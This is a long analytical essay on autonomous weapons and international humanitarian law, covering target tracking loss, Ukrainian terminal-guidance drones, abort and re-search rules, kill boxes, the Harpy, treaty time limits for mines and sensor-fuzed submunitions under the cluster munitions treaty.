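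None of these scores is a hit rate for weapons. Ding and colleagues deliberately chose difficult videos, including clips of shadows and reflections, so an ordinary flight towards a truck on an empty road should be easier. The truck also grows larger in the picture as the drone approaches. A drone can move its camera for a better view, which *VP-EVT* (2026) notes is impossible for software working on recorded video. The October 2026 paper introduces a test that measures how long a target stays lost and separates targets hidden behind something from targets that have left the picture.

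Tracking would be harder in war for other reasons. The driver of an army truck may try to escape tracking with smoke, decoys or a detour through traffic, and many weapons rely on radar or heat images instead of colour video. A public test also doesn't measure who is beside the target. It can show that following the same object after it disappears from view is still difficult in 2026, but not how often a particular missile fails to do so.

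### The last stage of flight in Ukraine

Small attack drones used in combat in Ukraine usually depend on a radio link, which jammers can cut near the target. Even a working link may delay control by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 45 metres in three seconds. Engineers have therefore built modules that take over the final approach. The operator finds and confirms the target, then switches on the module, and its software steers the drone the rest of the way.

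CSIS's March 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the report, systems can recognise and lock on to a target from about one kilometre away on average in combat, and from up to two kilometres in the best conditions. Earlier systems could do this from 300 metres. CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

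A strike counts as successful if it lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. The figures do not show how many of the unsuccessful drones hit nothing and how many hit something other than the chosen target. A drone that struck another enemy vehicle might count as a success.

A longer lock-on distance makes jamming less effective, but it also means the software must guide the drone for longer. At an assumed 25 metres a second, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds and a kilometre in 40. The average MOSEv2 video lasts about 19 seconds, so a target has more time to pass behind something during a one-kilometre approach than in most of those videos. The operator of at least one common system can still adjust the drone's path slightly if the link holds, but nobody can correct the drone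 once the link is lost.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is more sceptical about these modules. It describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", that drones had trouble homing on moving targets, and that cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

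This seems to contradict the one-kilometre average that CSIS reports, but the two may involve different cameras. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers a 90-degree view, a seven-metre truck 500 metres away is only four or five pixels long. Wu and colleagues found that objects of a few pixels give a tracker too little information. A camera that zooms in could track the same truck from much further away. The manufacturers that CSIS interviewed also had an interest in reporting good results.

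Both armies have also started using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. The institute attributes this partly to the slow progress of machine vision. The cable lets the operator see the target and steer until impact, so software never has to take over.

Newer reports suggest that software use is growing anyway. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, states that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) added in September that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Neither army seems to have published how often a drone hits a vehicle other than the one its operator marked.

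### Abort or search again

A designer has to decide what a weapon does if it loses its target and cannot contact anyone. It can abort, ending the attack without striking anything, or it can search again within a set time and area and strike if it finds a match.

The second option can be more or less cautious. A careless version strikes any object that matches. A stricter version strikes only if exactly one object in the area matches, but even this can go wrong, because the chosen truck may be inside a barn while one similar truck drives past. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the chosen truck is visible when the weapon looks again, and that the area holds *m* visible look-alikes on average, scattered at random. The chance that the weapon sees only the chosen truck is *s* × e^(−*m*), and the chance that it sees only a single look-alike is (1 − *s*) × *m* × e^(−*m*). The share of strikes that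 hit the chosen truck is therefore

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*).

The table gives strikes per 100 lost targets for both versions, using the truck in open country with two visible look-alikes per square kilometre. It assumes that the chosen truck is visible seven times in ten, that the weapon's sensors cover the whole circle the truck could have reached, and that the careless version picks among matches at random. Every entry would be zero under an abort rule.

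| Time since the truck was last seen | Any match: right truck | Any match: wrong truck | Sole match: right truck | Sole match: wrong truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 68 | 3 | 67 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 39 | 53 | 19 | 11 |
| 60 seconds | 13 | 86 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

After five seconds, always aborting would give up 67 correct strikes to avoid one wrong one. After 30 seconds, the stricter version makes more than one wrong strike for every two correct ones. After a minute it hardly ever strikes, so the attacker loses almost nothing by aborting then. On these invented figures, a short search followed by an abort makes more sense than either rule alone. The acceptable search time would be shorter in traffic and longer in a desert. A wrong strike that kills a family may also outweigh any number of destroyed trucks.

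Both rules require the weapon to detect that it has lost the target. If a tracker moves smoothly from the army truck to a similar one, it registers no loss and neither rule applies. The scores for absent objects suggest this is a serious weakness, at least in difficult scenes. An independent check would help, such as rejecting any truck that is further away than the chosen one could have driven.

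Civilian research may also favor trackers that keep looking for a lost target over those that stop. *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) describes drone tests in which a rival method stopped when its target stayed hidden for a long time, and counts this as a tracking failure. That standard suits a drone filming an athlete, but stopping may be the safest response for a weapon. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision models, so their weapons could inherit this bias toward finding something unless the engineers add a separate rule for giving up.

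The main military objection to aborting is that an enemy could defeat the weapon by hiding for a few seconds. Hiding is less effective if the weapon searches again, but countermeasures can then redirect it towards someone else. In 1982, British ships used chaff against incoming missiles, which went on to hit *Atlantic Conveyor*. That ship was at the edge of the search area, so a slightly smaller area might have left the missiles with nothing to hit. An aborted weapon also has to come down somewhere, which is easier to arrange at sea than over a town.

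If the link still works, a person can check any target the weapon has found again before it strikes. In Kunduz, the crew asked about the target and received the wrong answer within 15 seconds. A person could give a better answer if they saw the weapon's current picture beside the last one of the chosen target, and if the weapon did not strike while its coordinates and camera indicated different targets.

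## How large a designated box or area can be

A weapon that searches again for a lost truck needs a boundary to search within. Some weapons start with only a boundary, and no person has chosen a truck. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes missiles that planners program to look for one specific target in one specific area, and to abort if nothing there matches. The area only helps such a missile find a target that a person has already chosen. A person who releases a weapon to attack any trucks it finds in a district has chosen only the district.

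Three tests help separate these cases, which size alone does not. *Uniqueness* requires that only one object inside the boundary fits the target profile, and that it is the one the person chose. *Uniformity* requires that every object inside the boundary that fits the profile is a lawful target. *Foreseeability* requires that the user can know in advance what will enter the boundary before the time runs out. No treaty sets out the tests in this form, but they cover most of what the four positions disagree about.

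The identity view already requires uniqueness when a weapon's sensor starts scanning. An attack that doesn't meet this condition may still be lawful if uniformity holds, although there can be civilians near a lawful target, such as passengers on a bus beside it. Foreseeability determines how long the user can rely on either condition.

### A box on the image

Suppose the operator draws a box 20 metres long that contains the ammunition truck and the car behind it. If the weapon's profile fits only trucks, uniqueness holds despite the car. If the profile fits any vehicle and the car is an army car, uniformity holds, and it matters less which of the two the weapon hits. If the profile fits any vehicle and the car belongs to a family, both tests fail, even though the box is small.

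If the software fixes the box to a patch of ground, the truck leaves it in just over a second. On the busy road assumed earlier, about two other vehicles that the operator has not seen will pass through the box in the next minute. So a very small area can fail all three tests.

### A compound, and the rule on separate objectives

Suppose a walled compound in a town contains an armed group's weapons store, its headquarters and, between them, a family's home. If an operator marks the whole compound as the target, the nearest existing rule on how large a target can be is Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I. As Just Security's *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* explains, the article classes a bombardment, by any methods or means, as indiscriminate if it treats as one military objective several "clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar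 concentration of civilians.

The ICRC (2020) also lists the rule as customary law, which would bind the United States too. The ICRC calls the prohibition absolute and "not subject to feasibility", so an attacker cannot excuse a breach by arguing that separate strikes would have been impractical.

The rule does not specify a distance. One workable reading is that two objectives are clearly separated if an attacker could strike each without striking what lies between them. The required distance would then shrink as weapons become more accurate. Most Second World War bombers could not have separately attacked two factories 500 metres apart, but a weapon accurate to within a few metres can hit the store without hitting the house next door. On this reading, the operator may not treat the compound as one target. A defender of the attack could reply that the wall and the group's use of both buildings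 make the compound a single objective, and the rule's wording does not settle the point.

The rule also does not apply where there are few civilians. An ICRC report on explosive weapons cites the British military manual of 2004, which would permit weapons with a wider area of effect against tank formations scattered across an unpopulated desert than against a single communications site in a heavily populated area. The rule also covers only attacks on several military objectives, so if the compound held only the weapons store and the family's home, the attacker would have to apply the general rules on distinction and proportionality.

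Those general rules cover one case that resembles a search. ICIP's *IHL and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* describes a hypothetical commander who knows there is ammunition in a town but not where. Attacking the town with explosive weapons, without a specific military objective, would be indiscriminate. A weapon that searched the town and struck only the ammunition store would be different, but only if it could tell the store from other buildings, and marking the town as the search area would not help it do that.

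It is less clear how Article 51(5)(a) applies to a weapon that searches. The rule suits bombs that fall across a whole area, whereas a searching weapon strikes one object at a time. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the user can say that the weapon treated each tank as a separate objective. If the whole search is one attack, the user may be closer to breaking the rule, because that single attack was directed at an area containing several objectives. States that define "attack" broadly so that they can weigh military advantage across the whole of it might therefore find it harder to comply with this rule.

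Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, sets out what follows from different definitions of when an attack begins. The drafters of the Protocol reportedly considered that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. If an autonomous weapon likewise begins an attack each time it selects or even detects something, people would have to control each use of force so closely that they could make little or no use of such weapons. If a single attack begins when the weapon is activated, the user may not know how many strikes it will include. Brehm concludes that people must limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changes and adjust.

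Redrawing the boundary solves part of the problem in the compound. Buildings stay where they are, so if the operator marks only the store, it will be the only building inside the boundary for as long as it stands. It is much harder to foresee who will be in the compound, as the Kabul strike showed.

### Kill boxes

In American military doctrine, a "kill box" is an area of ground, with the airspace above it, where forces may attack under permissions agreed in advance. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids to coordinate aircraft, helicopters and artillery. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) reports that by the 1991 Gulf War, each box was 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) long and slightly less wide. From 2002, planners could divide a box into nine "keypads", each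 10 nautical miles square.

Marking a space is not enough to choose a target. An open kill box can cover up to 3,000 square kilometres, and its purpose is to coordinate attacks, not to make the whole area a target. Under the procedures of 2002, ground forces would not fire artillery into an open box above an agreed altitude, so that aircraft could attack there safely. In later doctrine, a blue box permits attacks from the air, and a purple box combines them with fire from the ground, in both cases without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the box. For a time, boxes also served as map references, and controllers could send an aircraft to one to refuel. Fillman and DeFore write that the entire purpose of a kill box is to show that coordination has already happened, so that forces can strike quickly.

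The permission therefore settles whether an attack would endanger friendly forces. A pilot who enters the box still has to find something and establish that it is a lawful target. If a commander sends in an autonomous weapon instead, both tasks depend entirely on the target profile. Brehm notes proposals to confine autonomous weapons to kill boxes or regions of heavy fighting. Such a rule would keep them away from other places, but it would not show that anything inside the box is a lawful target.

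Uniqueness is almost never achievable in a kill box on land. Uniformity is possible in an empty desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. Brehm accepts that users can arguably presume that objects with the shape and heat of enemy tanks are lawful targets, if the weapon's range is suitably restricted and it operates alone only for a limited period. The presumption becomes harder to defend with a larger area, a longer time or a broader profile. Relying on categories also faces a historical objection, because in the 1970s states rejected proposals to list types of lawful target and chose a definition that depends on the circumstances. Circumstances matter because a profile based on a tank's shape would still match an abandoned tank that children have climbed onto.

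Commanders can make a box more uniform by excluding parts of it. The ICRC report describes American "no-fire areas" that protect civilians and critical installations. It also mentions a reported Israeli rule from 1996 that artillery could not fire at targets within 300 metres of United Nations sites without permission from higher authority. A hundred such circles would remove less than 1 per cent of a full-sized kill box, so they would restrict the attacker little. However, they protect only fixed sites such as hospitals, not the ambulances on their way there.

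Closing a box is also difficult. Fillman and DeFore report that tests in 2021 confirmed that people still had to track the status of kill boxes by hand. In past large wars, headquarters may have updated the order that lists them up to 12 times a day. A pilot can hear on the radio that a box has closed, but a weapon without a communications link can't receive that message, so it needs its own time limit, set before launch.

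### Harpy's search zone

The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, patrols a zone. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, such a munition can fly longer than a homing missile, so it can look for missile sites that nobody knew about.

A Harpy that hunts unknown radars fails the uniqueness test by design. It does much better on uniformity, because its library contains the signals of hostile radars, which few civilian objects would match. A user can foresee what kind of object the Harpy will strike but, over nine hours, cannot foresee where a mobile radar will switch on or who will be near it. The table compares the four scales.

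| Marked space | Uniqueness | Uniformity | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-metre box fixed to a busy road | Lost in about a second | Fails if the profile fits civilian traffic | Lost within a minute |
| Walled compound in a town | Holds if the profile fits only the chosen building | Fails if it also fits the family's home | Good for buildings, poor for people |
| Kill box on land | Almost never holds | Possible in an empty desert | Poor wherever there is traffic |
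| Harpy's patrol zone | Absent if it seeks unknown radars | Good for the radars themselves | Good for the type of target, poor for its surroundings |

### How area and time combine

An operator can, in principle, survey what is inside a boundary before releasing a weapon, but it is harder to foresee what will enter afterwards. Enlarging an area in open country lengthens its edge, so more traffic crosses into it. On a single road, watching a longer stretch does not increase the number of arrivals, because traffic enters only at the two ends.

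Suppose there is one moving vehicle for every five square kilometres, and that vehicles travel at a kilometre a minute in random directions. The average number that cross into a square with sides of *s* kilometres in *T* minutes is the density times the speed times the perimeter times the time, divided by π because only some are heading towards the edge:

0.2 × 1 × 4*s* × *T* / π ≈ 0.25 × *s* × *T*.

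Doubling both the side and the time therefore quadruples the arrivals.

| Size of square | Moving vehicles inside at the start | Arrivals in 1 minute | Arrivals in 9 hours | Arrivals in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km a side | 0.2 | 0.25 | 140 | 370 |
| Keypad, 18.5 km a side | 69 | 5 | 2,500 | 6,800 |
| Kill box, 56 km a side | 620 | 14 | 7,600 | 20,000 |

About 370 vehicles enter a one-kilometre square that stays open for a day. Only five enter a keypad that is open for a minute, although it has more than 300 times the area. With the 69 vehicles already inside the keypad, the weapon could encounter about 74. These figures are invented and count a vehicle again if it leaves and returns, and traffic thins out at night, but none of that is likely to reverse such a large difference.

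Brehm describes a case of a small area that stayed dangerous for a long time. Turkish security forces laid anti-personnel mines in a military zone around their station. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into the zone and lost a leg. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the state had not deliberately endangered him, but found that it had violated his right to life by failing to take all the measures needed to remove the risk. The court applied human rights law, which is stricter than the law on attacks, but its reasoning is relevant to any bounded zone, because if the user of a weapon relies on a boundary, somebody has to keep people from crossing it.

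### A cap on the number of strikes

A boundary also does not limit how many times a weapon strikes. Brehm describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that its maker says can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. The original version could fire without human intervention, although by 2017 an operator had to unlock it first. If a gun like this fired on its own, the area it searched would never grow, but it could keep striking until it ran out of ammunition.

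Suppose one in 50 of the vehicles entering the one-kilometre square fits a weapon's profile. The weapon would then find about seven targets a day on average. To reduce that to one through area alone, the user would have to shrink the square to about 140 metres a side, which might make the weapon useless. A cap of one strike would prevent attacks on the other six without shrinking the square.

A cap on strikes works best if it matches the number of targets the user has seen. A commander who has observed four army trucks in a box has no basis for a fifth strike, because it would have to hit something else or one of the four again. Setting the cap at four also removes part of the uncertainty that Brehm identifies, since the commander knows before launch the largest possible number of strikes.

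However, the cap does not ensure that the weapon hits those four trucks. In the earlier example of one army truck among four civilian ones, a weapon limited to one strike would still be more likely to hit a civilian truck. Enemy decoys can also use up the permitted strikes, which protects the enemy but not the civilians. And a munition that destroys itself on impact, such as the Harpy, can strike only once anyway. A force that launches forty of them has authorised up to forty strikes, so a useful cap would have to cover every weapon released under the same decision.

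### Where the four positions draw the line

On the identity view, marking an area no longer counts as choosing a target once a second object inside it fits the target profile. The limit may therefore be a few metres on a busy road and many kilometres in an empty sea. Sending a Harpy after unknown radars never counts as choosing a target on this view, however small the zone.

The ICRC's position depends more on uniformity and foreseeability. The ICRC could accept a weapon that might strike any of several warships, provided that no civilians were present and the user could anticipate the effects. A kill box over inhabited land would be too large if it stayed active for almost any useful length of time. According to an article on the ICRC's blog (2023), automated targeting in loitering munitions already appears to have created significant uncertainty about when and where they use force. The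 "defined perimeter" in the Geneva group's December 2025 draft would not by itself remove that uncertainty.

People who would leave limits to the commander can accept the largest areas. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law requires a particular analysis before an attack but does not require a human to perform it, and that weapons may in future do it as well as people or better. If a weapon could reliably distinguish lawful from unlawful targets and weigh the harm to bystanders, the size of its area would matter much less. Jensen also quotes a suggestion that the fixed range limits of loitering munitions could serve as a model for control without human monitoring. But the Harpy, a loitering munition, only compares signals with a library, so Jensen's argument about future weapons gives no reason to allow it a larger zone now.

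Supporters of human approval at the moment of attack can accept a large search area, just as they can accept a long search. Brehm comes close to this position but would accept "frequent, periodic" control over each attack instead of continuous control. Larger areas require more frequent checks. With the traffic assumed above, an operator who checked the one-kilometre square once an hour would miss about 15 arrivals between checks. To reduce that to an average of one arrival, the operator would have to check every four minutes, or every four seconds in a full-sized kill box.

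## Time limits in the law on mines and torpedoes

States have twice written time limits into treaties on weapons that strike with no further human step, in 1907 for mines at sea and in 1996 for mines on land. None of the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons contains a figure for how often to check, and the intervals of four minutes and four seconds come from an example with invented traffic. Sceptics can take the lack of a figure in the drafts as a sign that states will never agree on one, but the two earlier treaties are evidence against that conclusion.

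### One hour for drifting mines

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. The convention sets no specific time limit for anchored mines that stay in place. States at war only undertake to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

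The delegates had the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 in mind. Hansard (1907) records a British member of Parliament asking the prime minister about the danger to neutral ships from mines adrift during and after that war. At The Hague, the Chinese delegates reported that mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians, and that two years after the war coastal vessels still needed special equipment to destroy mines (*The Two Hague Conferences*, 1908).

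Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines altogether. Italy and Japan proposed the one-hour limit as a compromise. They also offered an alternative wording that would let a mine stay live only while it posed no danger to neutral ships outside "the immediate sphere of hostilities". That wording is the closest thing to a reason for the limit, and the account does not explain why the delegates chose one hour rather than two. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts less than two kilometres in an hour but could drift about 1,300 kilometres in 30 days, so a time limit on a drifting mine also limits the area it can reach. A German admiral reportedly objected that a fleeing squadron might need to drop such mines to hold off its pursuers, and that a one-hour limit would make them useless for that purpose.

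The one-hour rule protects ships that arrive after the fighting. Sir Ernest Satow, a British delegate, told the conference that states at war should do nothing that could make the sea dangerous to neutrals long after the fleets had left. The rule does not make a mine hit the right ship. If a squadron dropped mines in front of an enemy cruiser and a neutral liner reached them first, ten minutes later, the mines would still have complied with the rule.

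The rule on torpedoes resembles the abort rule discussed earlier, under which a weapon that loses its target must not strike anything else. But the committee that drafted the torpedo rule treated spent torpedoes much like drifting mines, as objects that had to become harmless very quickly, so it was probably again concerned mainly with ships that came along later. It is also unclear when a modern homing torpedo has "missed", since it may be able to turn round and search again.

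The conference could not agree on a number for anchored mines. The Colonist's newspaper report *The Peace Convention* (August 1907) describes a Dutch proposal that anchored mines in an area of active operations should become harmless within two hours. Britain accepted it, but Germany opposed it with support from Austria and Russia. This is understandable, because a mine dropped during a chase is useful only briefly, while mines that guard a harbour may have to last for months.

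Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, speaking for Germany, argued much as people now do for leaving limits to the commander. He said that conscience, good sense and a sense of duty to humanity would guide sailors best, and that rules that might prove impossible to follow in some circumstances would weaken respect for the law. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, found this unconvincing because states do not rely on conscience alone to protect life and property at home.

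Higgins also thought that Article 6 of the convention in effect nullified Article 1, including its time limit, because it allowed states without suitable mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Russia and China were among the states that did not sign. The convention also applies only if every state fighting in a war is a party, which is one reason it has had little direct force. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, it has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. Read strictly, it also does not cover mines that sense a vessel without contact, such as CAPTOR.

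### Thirty days and 120 days

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the 1980 convention sets more precise limits, mainly for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery, missiles or aircraft scatter over an area. Each of these mines must have a mechanism to destroy itself. It must also self-deactivate, which means it becomes inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

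Manufacturers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms combined, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine 120 days after emplacement. Let *a* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct, and *b* the share of those that also fail to deactivate. The rule then requires

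*a* × *b* ≤ 0.001.

If *a* is at its maximum of 0.1, *b* can be at most 0.01, so the backup must work in at least 99 per cent of the mines that need it. A force that scatters 10,000 mines may therefore leave up to 1,000 unexploded after a month and up to 10 in working order after four months. A battery makes a good backup if the fuze depends on it, because a dead battery stops the timer but also prevents the mine from firing. Somebody still has to remove the explosive.

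The Protocol also lets users replace the time limit with a guarded boundary. Soldiers may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms if they mark and monitor the area, keep civilians out with a fence or other means, and clear the mines before abandoning it. They may use a mine that throws fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if it is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers keep civilians away.

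The drafting history explains the demand for self-destruction better than it explains the time limits. When the US Senate approved the 1980 convention, it recorded the president's intention to negotiate a self-destruct requirement for all remotely delivered mines. The Senate also wanted to confine hand-laid anti-personnel mines without such devices to controlled areas. Negotiators may have chosen time limits that American mines already met, though no published drafting record seems to confirm this. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, states that most American self-destructing mines had timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and that their batteries were designed to run out within 120 days. The Protocol's 120-day limit matches that battery life, and its 30-day limit is twice the longest timer.

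Armed forces also had some reasons of their own to want the timers that the rule required. GAO found that some American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use mines in places their own troops might have to cross. A mine that destroys itself on schedule reduces this problem.

States found it harder to agree on anti-vehicle mines, which may need to block a route for a long time. For remotely delivered mines of this type, the Protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that disables the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose. It does not specify a number of days. A United Nations paper from later talks on these mines lists "active life" and detectability as the most controversial issues. The talks never produced a new protocol.

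### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The largest published comparison between claimed and actual performance comes from the Gulf War, before states adopted the 1996 limits. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon rated their self-destruct mechanism 99.99 per cent reliable, based on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground. At that rate, about 12 mines should have failed, but a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

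If the contractor counted correctly, at least 1.7 per cent of the mines failed to destroy themselves, about 170 times the Pentagon's rate. The true rate would be higher if the other six sectors also held failed mines. If each held as many, it would be about 12 per cent, slightly above the Protocol's limit for 30 days. But the fighting was uneven across sectors, and GAO could not obtain counts for the other six.

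The contractor's data include 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although US forces reported firing only 432. The U.S. Department of Defense (2004) objected that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines in its draft and so implied too high a failure rate. Even without the RAAM mines, the data show 1,231 failures, or about 1 per cent of the other mines that US forces used. An American programme manager who visited the clearance operation considered its methods and records thorough. The US Army's own 1998 manual also gave an expected self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent for scatterable mines.

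The evidence suggests that the mechanisms usually worked but failed far more often than the tests implied. The 1-in-1,000 limit is harder to check because it counts only mines that still function, and the clearance teams did not separate these from the rest. They treated every unexploded mine as dangerous. Former employees told GAO that some mines had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the desert heat.

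A self-destruct mechanism can injure people even when it works. According to the Army manual, mines destroy themselves during the last fifth of their set time, so those in a field with 15-day timers explode at different times over three days. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that timers do not make the mines acceptable, because these explosions are unpredictable and some mechanisms fail.

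### Compliance and withdrawals

Parties to Amended Protocol II report on their own steps to meet its technical requirements and consult one another about problems, but nobody inspects their mines. They could postpone the time limits for existing mines until nine years after the Protocol entered into force in December 1998. The Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database, lists a declaration by Belarus under the clause allowing this.

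Many governments considered the limits inadequate from the start. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the failure to agree on a total ban led to the separate Ottawa Convention of 1997. The Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines whatever timer they have, so a mine can meet the Protocol's limits and still be banned. In 2024 the United States announced that it would supply Ukraine with mines that expire within two weeks, well under the Protocol's 30-day limit. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) concludes that Ukraine's use of them probably breaches the Ottawa Convention.

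Five states have since left that convention, citing the threat from Russia. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reported that the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

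Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because withdrawal does not take effect while a state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen its circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, find this argument hard to sustain, because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war.

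The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 30 and 120 days now matter more to them. This suggests that a numerical limit can survive where a ban does not, perhaps because an army that feels threatened can accept it more easily. It does not show that the limit protects civilians well enough. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but that total does not show how many of the mines had timers.

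### How far the comparison goes

In both treaties, states agreed on a specific time limit where it restricted armed forces relatively little. Drifting mines were useful only briefly, and the United States already had scatterable mines with timers. States could not agree on a limit for anchored mines and anti-vehicle mines, which often need to last to be militarily useful. This suggests that states could probably agree on a long maximum time for autonomous weapons. A limit of 24 hours, for example, would not restrict the Harpy, which can circle for at most nine hours. It would mainly affect weapons that land or lie in wait, and would protect people who come across them after the fighting.

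A time limit on a mine would not preserve a person's choice of target, because the user never chose one. Suppose nine in ten people who use a path are civilians. The first person to step on a mine there has a 90 per cent chance of being a civilian, whether the timer is set to 4 hours or 15 days. A shorter timer makes it less likely that anyone steps on the mine, and helps most if soldiers soon leave and civilians return. A limit meant to keep a weapon on its chosen target would have to vary with the target, as the earlier calculations showed.

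A mine's timer is also a physical part in every copy of the mine, usually with a few fixed settings. Engineers can test thousands of copies and count the failures. An autonomous weapon's time limit may exist only in software, so two physically identical weapons could leave the same depot, one with a limit of ten minutes and the other with a limit of eight hours.

The events that trigger the 1907 convention's rules may transfer better to other weapons than its one-hour figure. The one-hour limit starts when control of the mine ends, so a similar rule could let an operator supervise a weapon for as long as the data link held and start the clock only when it failed. The rules that mines must become harmless when they break their moorings, and torpedoes when they miss, set no time limit. A comparable rule would require a weapon to become harmless once it loses its target or leaves its area, however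 fast the target moves. But a mine can be built to react mechanically when its cable breaks, whereas a tracker may not detect that it has lost its target.

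## Sensor-fuzed submunitions and the single-target rule in the cluster munitions treaty

A sensor-fuzed submunition is a small weapon that a shell or bomb releases above the ground. It looks for a vehicle only while it falls, so its search ends within seconds without a timer, whether or not it has found anything. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small explosives but exempts a few that work in this way. One condition of the exemption is that each submunition must be designed to detect and engage "a single target object". This condition does not require that object to be a target a person chose.

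### How the submunition finds a vehicle

The person who orders the attack picks a place, usually because someone has reported enemy vehicles there. A gun fires a shell towards it, or an aircraft drops a bomb. The shell or bomb opens in the air and releases its submunitions, which slow down and start to spin. Each has a sensor that points down at a slant, so the spin sweeps its view in a circle over the ground. The circle shrinks as the submunition falls, so the sensor scans a spiral in towards the point below.

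If the readings match the target profile, which may combine heat with radar or other measurements, the submunition fires a slug of metal down at the vehicle. Otherwise it is supposed to destroy itself. Article 36 points out that a slug typically does much less damage to nearby people and objects than a warhead that throws blast and fragments over a wide area.

The person has chosen the place, and the sensor's readings determine which vehicle there the weapon hits. If the sensor points at an angle *θ* from the vertical and the submunition is at height *h*, the radius of the circle on the ground is

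*r* = *h* × tan *θ*.

Suppose the search starts at 150 metres with the sensor at 30 degrees. These are illustrative round numbers, not a real weapon's settings. The first circle has a radius of 87 metres and encloses about 24,000 square metres, the area of three or four football pitches. A submunition falling at 15 metres a second would search it in 10 seconds, and one falling three times as fast would take just over 3 seconds. Starting at half the height would cut the area to a quarter.

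Suppose an observer reports the ammunition truck from the road example and the gunners centre the search on it exactly. Because the sensor spirals inward, it passes over everything else in the circle before it reaches the truck. If the submunition fires at the first match, it will hit any look-alike in the circle instead. On the busy road assumed earlier, the chance of another truck of that make within the circle is about 3 per cent, but the chance of another match rises to about 29 per cent if the profile accepts any warm vehicle.

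The truck also has to be in the circle when the search begins. Using the earlier figures for location error, it could leave the circle about 5 seconds after the last observation, and an artillery shell may take much longer to arrive. Gunners can aim ahead of the truck, but if the driver turns off or stops, the submunition will search whatever traffic has taken the truck's place.

The search is brief and covers a small area, but the choice of target behind it may already be out of date. Article 36 distinguishes a weapon's range from the space over which its sensor can trigger force. A shell can fly many kilometres without selecting a target. Limits on the search apply only to the last few seconds and don't shorten the delay before them.

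### The five conditions in Article 2(2)(c)

The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c), in the text held by the United Nations, then removes some munitions from the definition. They must have all of the following characteristics, whose stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions:

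1. The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

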